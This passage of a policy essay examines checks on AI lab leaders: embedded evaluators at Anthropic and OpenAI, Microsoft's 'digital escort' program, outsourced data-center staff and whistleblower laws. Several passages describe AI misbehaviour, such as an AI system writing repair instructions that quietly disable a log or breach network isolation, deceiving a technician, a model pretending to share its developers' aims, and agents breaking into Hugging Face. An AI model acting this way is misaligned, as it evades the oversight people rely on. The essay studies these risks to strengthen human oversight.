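Labs also admit some outsiders specifically to investigate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to report key findings "without editorial control", but as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

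On October 15 Anthropic announced terms much closer to its pledge. Six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

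Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety and wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It asks that evaluators have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes noticing when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, although those examiners have the state's backing and METR has a contract. A technician at a hosting company works for a separate employer, but that employer earns its money from the lab. She also lacks the expertise, the access and usually the freedom to publish.

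METR's access has already produced a disagreement that no technician could have raised. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's companion study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is heavily redacted. It reports that Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers, and that METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely. Readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

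An evaluator's business ties to the lab matter too. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays it directly for the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the lab they assess.

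OpenAI has been more restrictive. On November 16 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors may receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they can speak to. AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that the field has no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that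 it expects to deepen the relationships.

Even if OpenAI employees confide in Apollo, its terms prevent Apollo from publishing information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The blogger thezvi reproduces these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

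OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and one of the dismissed researchers wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to.

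Even experts with access can fail to understand what they see. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site investigating. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

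An evaluator reads a lab's records of its training runs, while staff at the company that hosts its computing know how much power the machines used and when. Someone who could question both might catch a lab that had left a large run out of its records. However, the access that Anthropic and OpenAI describe covers their models, documents and own employees.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft has used outside workers to monitor other people's work, though many of the monitors cannot understand it. The investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

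The Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft sells the department cloud computing, but the engineers who maintain its cloud work around the world, including in China. Defense officials suggested hiring US citizens to do the maintenance directly. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft program manager who negotiated with the government, told ProPublica that the labor costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Microsoft instead had US citizens with security clearances supervise the foreign engineers remotely. It began using these "digital escorts" around 2016, at first through the defense company Lockheed Martin and later through staffing firms. The data is the most sensitive below the classified level and includes material that directly supports military operations.

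An engineer in China files an online ticket to work on a problem. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket and meets the engineer in a video call. The engineer briefly describes the job, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and sends the commands. The escort then copies and pastes them into the federal cloud, with limited inspection. The engineer never has direct access to the system, and Microsoft relies partly on this to defend the practice.

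Insight Global, a staffing firm, employed about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these interactions a month. It advertised for another in January 2025, with pay starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a "secret" security clearance, and specific technical skills were "nice to have". One escort told ProPublica that people were hired for their clearances, not because they were software engineers. Many were former military personnel with little coding experience. Insight Global replied that it assesses candidates' technical abilities and trains them, and that a clearance is only one of the requirements.

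Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script named as a server repair did something malicious. He said escorts were mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data. Their presence could not prevent bad behavior, he said, but it allowed for "a recording and a witness", and an escort who suspected something would end the session and file a report. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, said the remaining risk was minimal because Microsoft or the government could be alerted to problems through audit logs, which record activity on the system. Microsoft also cited automated code reviews and a process called Lockbox, in which one of its US employees reviews requests.

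This defense has some force, because a recording helps investigators later and may deter an engineer who knows about it. But somebody competent has to examine the recording, and they may do so too late. The escort who spoke to ProPublica was confident that Microsoft would catch a malicious update but did not know whether it would do so before the damage was done. Timing matters more for stolen model weights, which nobody can take back, than for a misconfigured firewall. ProPublica did not report any attack by an escorted engineer, though it noted how hard it would be to know of one.

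The escorts could still judge the arrangement without being able to judge the commands. The one who spoke to ProPublica had warned Microsoft repeatedly, over several years, that the escorts lacked the skills for the job. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, went to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress, and the inspector general he reached referred the matter to management. Workers who cannot understand a particular action may still see that nobody is checking it properly, which is probably the most useful thing outsourced staff in this position can report.

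People higher up had less information. Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025, which ProPublica later obtained, described escorted access without mentioning that the unscreened workers could be foreigners abroad, or that the escorts could work for a staffing firm. Microsoft paid Kratos, the company that assessed its compliance. Kratos denied that its fees influenced its findings. The Defense Department's chief information officer under President Biden said he had never heard of the escort practice.

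Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Defense Department's cloud in July 2025, after ProPublica's first article on the practice. The department later tightened its rules. According to ProPublica, only personnel from "non-adversarial countries" may now work on its cloud systems, and escorts must be "technically qualified" in the code or technology to which they provide access. Logs must identify the escort and the person escorted, and record the commands run and settings changed. Federal guidance had long recommended technically qualified escorts for on-site maintenance. The new rule extends this to remote work, where the gap in skills between escorts and engineers had been widest.

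### Repair instructions written by an AI

A technician in an AI data center could find himself in a similar position. This is an inference from the Microsoft case, because no comparable incident at an AI data center seems to be on record.

Suppose an AI system diagnoses a fault and instructs a technician who works for the host to replace a network card, move a cable to another port and run a short script. He can check that he is at the right rack and that the card fits. He probably cannot tell whether moving the cable connects the lab's training machines to a network they were supposed to stay off, or whether the script disables a log. Like the escort, he carries out somebody else's decision, and the lab can truthfully say that a person was involved.

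In some ways a technician would be worse placed than an escort. Escorts were at least assigned to watch, and they had a procedure for stopping the session. A technician's job is to finish the repair, and his employer may judge him by how many he finishes. An AI system can also do much of the software work without him and call on him only for physical tasks. A pasted command normally leaves a log entry, but a moved cable may leave no trace unless the technician records it.

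Unlike the escorts, he could also ask the AI system to explain each step, or ask a different system to check the instructions. That check is worth more if the second system does not come from the lab whose machines he is repairing, since an AI workforce loyal to that lab's leaders could give him a convincing explanation for any instruction.

The Defense Department's rule suggests what a lab or host could require. The technician would have to understand the equipment well enough to question an instruction. A log would name the AI system that wrote the instruction, the person who authorized that system to act, and the technician who carried it out. The host would keep its own copy of the log so that the lab's leaders could not delete the only one. These measures cost money, and Microsoft rejected hiring qualified US citizens for its government cloud because of the expense. A host that earns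 more when repairs go quickly also has little reason to pay for technicians who stop to ask questions.

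## To whom outsourced staff are loyal

A technician who recognizes a suspicious instruction still has to be willing to do something about it. Outsourcing could make him more or less willing. An outsourced technician owes the lab's leaders nothing, so he may find it easier to refuse them. But he may also have no reason to care who controls the lab, and his employer wants to keep the lab's business.

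### The case for and against relying on outsiders

A lab's direct employees have several reasons to side with its leaders. Many own shares or expect to, and would lose money if a scandal damaged the company. Some joined because they believe in its mission. Employees' careers may also depend on what the leaders think of them. A security firm's guard at the Abilene data center has none of these ties. OpenAI's valuation doesn't affect his wages, and he would have had little reason to sign the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

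OpenAI's leaders didn't choose him either. A chief executive could pick a small staff for loyalty, but a security firm looks for guards who are available and have clean records. It would have trouble selecting for devotion to a customer's chief executive even if asked. Outsourced staff are therefore likely to hold a more ordinary mix of opinions than a handpicked staff, and some will dislike the lab or AI in general.

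Outsourced staff's weaker ties to a lab can also make them less likely to resist its leaders. An employee who joined because the lab promised to develop AI safely can hold its leaders to that promise, and may feel betrayed if they break it. A cleaner who took a job there because the night shift suited her has no such expectation, and may see a struggle over control of the lab as a quarrel among rich people. Her employer sells reliable service, so it risks losing the contract if she makes trouble, and it can send someone else to clean.

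The optimistic view assumes that outsourced staff feel little attachment to the client, and that people with little attachment to an organization are more willing to object to what its leaders do. Researchers have studied both assumptions, though apparently not in data centers.

### Attachment to both employer and client

People employed by one company to work for another often become attached to both. Liden, Wayne and colleagues (2003), in *The dual commitments of contingent workers*, studied 98 contingent workers whom an agency had assigned to a client company. The workers reported whether they found each organization's procedures fair, whether they felt supported by it, and how committed they were to it. The client's managers reported how committed each worker seemed and how much the worker voluntarily helped others.

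Workers who thought the client's procedures were fair felt more supported by the client, and those who felt supported were more committed to it. The same held for the agency. The client's managers also rated the more committed workers as more helpful. This is more convincing than a questionnaire alone because the ratings come from managers, not from the workers themselves. But the sample is small, and managers may treat helpful people better.

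The sample in Coyle-Shapiro and Morrow (2006), *Organizational and client commitment among contracted employees*, is closer to a data center's regular contractors. They surveyed long-term employees of four British companies that delivered a service for a government body, and measured "affective" commitment, which means emotional attachment as opposed to needing the job. Employees felt more attached to the government body if they thought it supported them and found it an attractive organization. Their attachment to their own employer also helped explain their attachment to the government body, even after the researchers accounted for how they saw that body.

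Outsourced workers' loyalty to their employer and their loyalty to its client seem to reinforce each other more than they compete. A security firm that treats its guards well may also be creating goodwill toward its customers. If so, a separate employer is less likely to give workers an independent point of view.

Support from the client may also strengthen loyalty to the employer. A follow-up study with the same main title, *Organizational and client commitment among contracted employees*, looked at temporary workers instead of long-term ones. Those who felt that the client supported them were more attached to both the client and their agency. They also showed more "continuance" commitment to both, meaning that they felt they had too much to lose by leaving.

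*Commitment Systems in Cross boundary Work* (Rossenberg, 2022) describes a less harmonious relationship, in which some companies compete with their own clients for their employees' commitment. It notes that many organizations manage people they do not employ and employ people they do not manage. At Abilene, for example, Oracle's security managers supervise guards who are employed by outside firms.

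Small things in daily work seem to matter a good deal to the loyalty of outsourced staff. In a survey of 197 contingent workers, *The Effects of Variable Work Arrangements on the Organizational Commitment* found that commitment to the agency was correlated with satisfaction with pay and the agency's support. Commitment to the client was correlated with the client's support, good relations with co-workers and enjoyment of the job. *Second-class citizen?*, a study of 623 contract workers, found that their attachment to the client and to their employer, and their intention to quit, depended partly on whether they felt the client gave them a status similar to that of its regular employees. Security restrictions on what contractors can see probably weaken their attachment to a lab by reminding them that they are outsiders.

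Applying these findings to Abilene requires deciding who the client is. The studies involve an employer and a client, but a guard at Abilene works for a security firm that serves Oracle, which serves OpenAI. Oracle's managers are the ones who can treat him fairly, support him and make him feel like one of the staff. He may have no feelings about Altman, as the optimistic view assumes, and still not want to make Oracle lose a major customer. For a technician on Oracle's own payroll, Oracle is the only employer to be loyal to.

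The findings apply best to a vendor's employee who works with a lab's staff every day and has an account on its systems. She resembles the people in these studies, and she has the co-workers and contact with managers that are associated with commitment to a client. She is also the outsourced worker most likely to learn what the lab is doing, while contractors with no attachment to it mostly see doors, racks and power meters. The contractors who know the most about a lab are therefore probably also among the most attached to it.

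### Contingent workers and whistleblowing

There is some evidence against the other assumption, that weak attachment makes people readier to object. *Outsiders Looking In* (Holderness, Scheetz and Wall, 2023) compared the whistleblowing intentions of 146 workers, some in traditional full-time jobs and some in contingent ones. The contingent workers were significantly less likely to say they would blow the whistle. The difference appeared to come partly from feeling powerless, and partly from the workers' commitment to the organization and their "organizational citizenship behavior", the habit of doing more than a job requires.

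If reporting is a kind of extra work, it makes sense that people who care about an organization are more inclined to do it, since reporting takes time, annoys people and seldom benefits the person who does it. A contractor's detachment may therefore make him less likely to report, rather than freer to speak as optimists assume.

The study measured what people said they would do, and many who say they would report wrongdoing keep quiet when it happens. It also provides little evidence about wrongdoing by the people at the top. An employee who cares about her company has a reason to report a colleague who steals from it. But if the chief executive does wrong and claims it is for the company's good, the same feeling could make her defend him, as most of OpenAI's staff defended Altman against the board.

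The study also did not examine refusal, which needs less proof than reporting and may need less commitment. A contractor with another job waiting might find refusing fairly easy, but this is speculation, and no study of contingent workers seems to have tested it.

Outsourced staff could still serve as a check even if the result applies fully to AI labs. Holderness and colleagues compared contingent workers with traditional employees, but in a lab that has automated its research, many of the traditional employees would be gone, and the alternative to a reluctant contractor might be nobody. The study's lesson about powerlessness is more useful. No one can order a guard to care about a lab, but a regulator could make him less powerless by giving him a phone number and making sure that someone with authority answers it.

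### How long technicians and guards stay

Loyalty and a sense of what is normal also take time to develop. According to Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), based on a worldwide survey with 864 respondents, junior and mid-level operations staff leave data centers more often than anyone else. They leave particularly often at colocation providers, even though these providers offer more mentoring and shorter shifts than companies that run their own data centers.

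The survey does not give a turnover rate. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025), a separate analysis of data center owners and operators, found that 57% of respondents named junior and mid-level operations staff among the jobs with the highest turnover, and 30% named operations managers. Respondents could choose up to three jobs, so these figures show where companies think turnover is worst, not how many people leave.

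About three-quarters of respondents from companies with their own data centers said that departing workers had typically stayed for more than three years. An electrician with three years at one site would know its usual power use and notice a month when it was abnormal. New campuses like Abilene can't yet have many workers with that much time on site. The survey also mostly covers ordinary data centers, so it doesn't show whether technicians who look after AI chips behave differently.

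Guards leave much faster, although the published figures look contradictory. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, used US Census Bureau data to put annual turnover in the security industry at 50.8% in 2023, against 38.4% in the whole private sector (*Low Standards Hurt Security Officers’ Ability To Make Ends Meet*). A UC Berkeley Labor Center report put it at 89% in 2024, against 66% for the private sector, according to The Next Web's *Security guards quit at nearly twice the rate of other workers* (2026). Such a jump in a single year isn't plausible, and the private-sector figures differ by a similar proportion, so the two analyses must be measuring turnover differently. Both imply that guards leave about a third more often than other workers, well short of the "nearly twice" in The Next Web's headline.

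Low pay is an obvious reason. The median guard earns $18.70 an hour, or $36,282 a year, and 43% have no health insurance through an employer or union, according to the guards' campaign Stand for Security (2026), which summarizes the Berkeley report. Only about half of US states set a minimum number of training hours for unarmed guards, and those minimums range from 4 to 48.

Guards who work for contractors are worse off than guards who work directly for the organization they protect. In 2022 they earned a median of $16.83 an hour, against $18.59 for direct employees, according to the Center for American Progress. Among full-time guards, 45.9% of those at contractors had no health insurance through their employer or union, compared with 29.4% of direct employees. Contractors employed nearly three in five guards in 2023, up from less than half in 2004.

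Using data from the 1980s and 1990s, Dube and Kaplan (2010) found a similar pattern in *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?* They estimated that outsourcing lowered guards' wages by 8% to 24%, depending on the method. Some newer estimates are much smaller. All these figures include guards at places like shopping centers and hospitals, and a company protecting billions of dollars' worth of chips may well pay more. But Oracle's advertisement for a security manager at Abilene lists retaining contract guards among the duties, so Oracle evidently doesn't assume they will stay.

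High turnover could either help or hurt a check on leadership. A guard who plans to leave next month has less to lose by speaking out, and a former guard has less still, unless he signed a non-disclosure agreement. But a guard who can easily find a similar job will often respond to a bad situation by leaving, and his replacement won't know what has changed, such as that visitors have started coming every night.

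Better pay can help guards notice more. After San Francisco's airport adopted a living wage policy, security screeners' income rose 55% and turnover fell significantly. The Center for American Progress, citing earlier research, reports that the lower turnover saved employers about $4,275 for each employee they would otherwise have replaced, and helped screeners detect more security breaches. Looking for prohibited items is very different from noticing a chief executive's abuse of power, but both are easier for people who have had time to get to know the workplace.

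Higher pay might also make guards more loyal to their employer, since the survey of 197 contingent workers linked satisfaction with pay to commitment to the agency. Supporters of in-house guards have long presented this kind of loyalty as an advantage, and *Contract Labor* (Dalton, 1993) examined their claim that in-house staff are better qualified, more loyal and less likely to leave. A loyal guard is clearly better for a business worried about theft, but whether one is better for a public worried about the business's own leaders depends on what the guard is loyal to.

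Employers can also respond to turnover by not replacing the people who leave. The Next Web reports that some customers of Asylon, which supplies patrol drones and robot dogs, have used them to leave vacant guard posts unfilled. Asylon's chief executive says its service costs $120,000 to $170,000 a year, compared with about $250,000 for a human guard post staffed around the clock. One remote employee supervises six to eight robots. These are the vendor's figures, Asylon has only about 25 customers, and people still verify every threat. But a site that replaces departing guards with robots can reduce its guard force without layoffs. It then has fewer people who could notice something wrong and more video, which goes first to a vendor's operators.

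### Contractors who acted against a client's wishes

Contractors can betray a client for reasons unrelated to the public interest. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 12 named partners and about 40 other organizations so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them. On the day of the announcement, a small group from a private Discord channel also got in.

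The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model apparently guessed its web address from knowledge of how Anthropic names the addresses of other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. Hackers had obtained that information from the AI training startup Mercor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor and helped make the access possible. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems.

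Members said they were motivated by curiosity, and Bloomberg reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks. They kept using it regularly and showed it to Bloomberg's reporter. None of this was a useful check on Anthropic's leaders. The group did not accuse the company of an abuse, and it undermined a precaution the company had taken to protect the public. The contractor evidently felt free to ignore the client's wishes, as optimists hope contractors will, but used that independence to pursue a hobby.

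Some security specialists would take this as a reason to admit fewer outsiders. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He is probably right, but a lab that admits fewer outsiders also has fewer potential witnesses to misconduct by its leaders.

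Money is a more familiar motive, and low pay makes a worker cheaper to bribe. A researcher who earns $5 million a year would be expensive to bribe. For a median guard, $36,000 would be a full year's wages, and a government that wanted a model's weights could easily afford it. Indifference to the lab's leaders would not stop a guard from taking a bribe, and the lab's own chief executive could also pay him to look away.

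Two contractors objected to Microsoft's digital escort program. One, an escort, kept warning Microsoft, and the other went to the government. Neither seems to have gained anything from objecting. An escort's starting pay was about the same as a guard's, so low pay evidently doesn't rule out acting on principle.

Anthropic's contractor and the Microsoft escort both worked for outside companies, so their weak ties to the client cannot explain why the contractor broke the rules for fun while the escort kept complaining through the proper channels. The escort's persistence might suggest that he cared about Microsoft, or at least about doing the job properly, which would fit the finding that committed workers are more willing to report.

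Outsourcing can at most remove one reason to stay silent, because weak loyalty to a client does not make someone willing to act in the public interest. A contractor with no attachment to a lab may have no interest in the public either, and will then probably do whatever is easiest. A lab's direct employee may report its leaders because he is devoted to its mission, as the OpenAI staff who asked the US securities regulator to investigate their company may have done.

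A worker might find that motive in loyalty to something other than the employer or the client. Many of Microsoft's escorts had served in the military, and a veteran who saw military data at risk could have felt a duty to the country. Engineers may feel a similar duty to their profession. Some guards belong to a union. Members pay the union's officials, so a guard could take a concern to them without going through his firm or the host. But the officials mainly work on wages and benefits. For example, the Service Employees International Union's agreements with security contractors cap what guards pay for health insurance at $95 a month in Indianapolis and $150 in Minneapolis, according to the Center for American Progress. The officials would also know even less than the guard about what a lab's models were doing.

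## What happens to outsourced workers who object or report

Unions have won settlements for data center workers who got into trouble for speaking up. The clearest examples involve two technicians at Google's data center in Moncks Corner, South Carolina, who worked for Modis, a staffing firm in the Adecco Group. Both had complained about pay or working conditions. Neither accused Google's leaders of abusing their power, so the cases show only how outsourced staff fare when they raise the kind of complaint that US labor law covers best.

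### Two technicians at a Google data center

Shannon Wait worked for a Google contractor, replacing heavy computer parts in hot server rooms. The Alphabet Workers Union filed a charge against Google, its parent company, Modis and Adecco with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organize. The charge alleged that the companies had suspended Wait in early 2021 for supporting a union, forbidden employees to discuss pay with coworkers, and told her that she could not join the union because she worked for a contractor. The union's *Google, Modis Must Post Notices Informing Workers of Rights* (2021) reports that Wait had her job back within a week. In March, less than two months after the charge, a settlement required Google and Modis to remove the suspension from her file and post notices telling everyone at the site that they could join a union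 and discuss wages, hours and working conditions.

Tuesday Carne, who worked at Google through a staffing firm, lost her job after she raised holiday pay at a regular meeting of employees and management. Her termination letter described her as "un-Googley", a vague term that people at Google use for a bad attitude, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Google Contractor Fired for Being “UnGoogley” Awarded Settlement by NLRB* (2023). The union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) in December 2021. The agency dismissed it in March 2022 and revoked the dismissal that June, according to its docket, *Modis E&T LLC and Alphabet, Inc. and Google LLC* (2021). The parties settled in July 2023, more than 19 months after the charge. Carne received back pay for lost wages and front pay, which usually compensates someone who is not returning to the job.

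Most of this account comes from the union, which had an interest in presenting the settlements as victories. It says, for example, that Google and Modis had to acknowledge wrongdoing publicly in Carne's case. The docket confirms that both companies faced the charge and that the case ended in a settlement, but the agency releases the agreement only on request.

The law helped Wait and Carne because they had talked about their own jobs. The National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to organize and to discuss pay and conditions with one another. If Carne had told the same meeting that Google was hiding a training run from a regulator, the act would probably not have protected her, because that has nothing to do with technicians' terms of employment. Even with a union, a lawyer and a complaint that the act clearly covered, she waited a year and a half for a remedy and described the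 dismissal as an enormous financial burden.

### When a client counts as an employer

The union could name Google in both charges, even though Modis employed the technicians, because US law recognizes joint employment, in which a company is legally responsible for workers formally employed by another. Whether a client counts as a joint employer depends mainly on how much control it has over matters such as hiring, pay, discipline and daily supervision. The NLRB has changed its test several times since 2015, mainly over whether the client must actually use that control or only have a contractual right to it. Because the parties settled both Moncks Corner cases, no judge decided whether Google was a joint employer there.

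Whether the client is a joint employer matters because a client rarely needs to dismiss an outsourced worker itself. It can ask the staffing firm to send someone else, and the firm can say it only did what its customer wanted. If the client is a joint employer, the worker has a claim against the company that asked for the replacement.

A court might find that Oracle jointly employs the guards at Abilene because it helps choose and train them. That argument would be much harder to make against OpenAI, which is further removed from the guards. Labs also have a legal reason to keep their distance from the host's technicians, since training them and handling their complaints would make a lab look more like their employer.

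California law may push AI labs to protect outsourced workers who report problems. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to companies, notes that the state defines "employee" and joint employer liability broadly. It suggests that AI developers may therefore want to make sure their service providers and contractors also follow the state's whistleblower rules.

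### Non-disclosure agreements

Two electricians who described conditions at Abilene to TIME insisted on anonymity because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. They said that handwashing stations sometimes did not work, that managers called cold drinking water a "luxury", and that workers had lost their fans during the Texas summer. One said he worked 60-hour weeks and had a panic attack on site. Oracle replied that the site was "far safer than most" and recorded safety incidents at a rate about 2.5 times lower than industry norms, but it declined to provide supporting data.

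These complaints concern working conditions, as did those the law protected at Moncks Corner. US labor law also generally allows employees to discuss their conditions with journalists, so an agreement forbidding it may be unenforceable. The electricians still hid their names. An electrician who isn't sure of his rights can find out for certain only by risking his job and perhaps a lawsuit. One of them also said that undocumented workers on the site were too scared to speak out about anything. Crusoe, the site's developer, says it hires only people authorized to work in the United States.

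Non-disclosure agreements are common in construction and in AI infrastructure projects, where managers say they need them to protect trade secrets, Chow reports. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, is a joint analysis of a bill in Congress by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns about AI, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Gitau and colleagues argue that making an agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower helps only people who know their rights and are willing to take a risk. They argue that a larger group says nothing because they believe, correctly or not, that they have signed away the right to report. They recommend copying the US securities regulator's Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede people from contacting the regulator, whether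 or not anyone was deterred.

Labs' direct employees have faced similar pressure with more money at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An outsourced electrician has no equity to lose, but he is less likely to get sympathetic press coverage if his employer enforces an agreement against him.

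### Which laws cover outsourced staff

The word "contractor" causes confusion in whistleblower law because lawyers often use it for an independent contractor, a self-employed person whom the lab pays directly. A guard from a security firm is the firm's employee, not the lab's. A law that covers only employees may therefore stop the firm from punishing him but leave the host or the lab free to have him removed. Each law also limits what a worker may report and to whom.

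| Law or bill | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | Employees, including those of staffing firms | Pay, hours and working conditions | Coworkers, unions, the NLRB and others | In force |
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Employees in all industries, but not independent contractors | Violations of law | Government agencies, supervisors, or colleagues able to investigate | In force |
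| California SB 53 | "Covered employees" responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, or covered colleagues able to investigate | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's general whistleblower law, on which the RAISE Act relies | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | In force; the RAISE Act follows in January 2027 |
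| Federal contractor laws (41 U.S.C. § 4712 and 10 U.S.C. § 4701) | Employees of federal contractors and subcontractors | Waste, abuse or illegality relating to a contract; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Members of Congress and its committees, among others | In force |
| S. 4631, on federal contractors | The same people, plus contractors themselves | The same; also protects refusal of illegal orders relating to a contract | The same | Passed the Senate in May 2026 |
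| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | AI security lapses; federal violations involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Congress, regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, or the worker's own employer | Pending |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, as applied to the AI Act | Employees, the self-employed, and staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities, and in limited cases the public | Directive in force; link to the AI Act due from August 2026 |

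California's general statute covers employees in every industry, so it should prevent a security firm in the state from punishing a guard who reports a crime at a lab to the police. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects reports about more than violations of law, but only for "covered employees," who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that these incidents include unauthorized access to model weights that causes harm, so the group could include anyone at a lab who works on information security. On that reading, a guard employed by the lab might qualify, but one employed by a security firm would not. According to LawAI, a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat him as an employee.

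SB 53 gives employees particularly weak protection for reporting abuses by a lab's leaders. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert help in making a biological weapon, an AI system escaping control, or an AI system committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. If a chief executive ordered an AI system to attack a rival, an employee would have to rely on the ordinary protection for reporting a crime. If he had the model trained to be secretly loyal to him, which may not be illegal, neither that protection nor SB 53's catastrophic risk rule would clearly apply. An employee could still report false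 public statements about how the lab manages catastrophic risk, since SB 53 makes those illegal for large developers.

California's labor commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, a small amount for a large developer, which SB 53 defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A worker who sues can also seek damages, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report a serious danger to even one person, according to LawAI. The state will rely on that law to protect people who report concerns about AI companies, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's law on powerful AI models, in December 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act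 For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union has gone furthest toward covering people several contracts away from a lab. Its 2019 whistleblower directive explicitly covers people who work under the supervision of a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The AI Act applies the directive to reports that the act was breached, but a worker still has to connect what she saw to one of the act's rules. LawAI notes that the directive, unlike California law, also protects whistleblowers' family members.

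### The federal contractor laws

Since 2013, US law has protected employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing, even though the government does not employ them. That law is the closest American precedent for protecting a lab's outsourced staff. Gitau and colleagues argue that when an outside company's employees inspect or evaluate a lab's models, protection should likewise "travel with their work".

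The precedent also shows that legal protection may do little. In 2016 Congress made these protections permanent for nearly all federal contractors except those in intelligence work. Support for the change had grown after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Energy Department handled retaliation complaints at ten of its largest nuclear facilities. The department, which depends heavily on contractors, had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years, according to the Miami Herald's *Whistleblower protections expanded to include government contractors*. A government that needs a contractor to keep a nuclear site running has reasons to avoid penalizing it, and it might be just as reluctant to penalize a host that runs the country's largest data centers.

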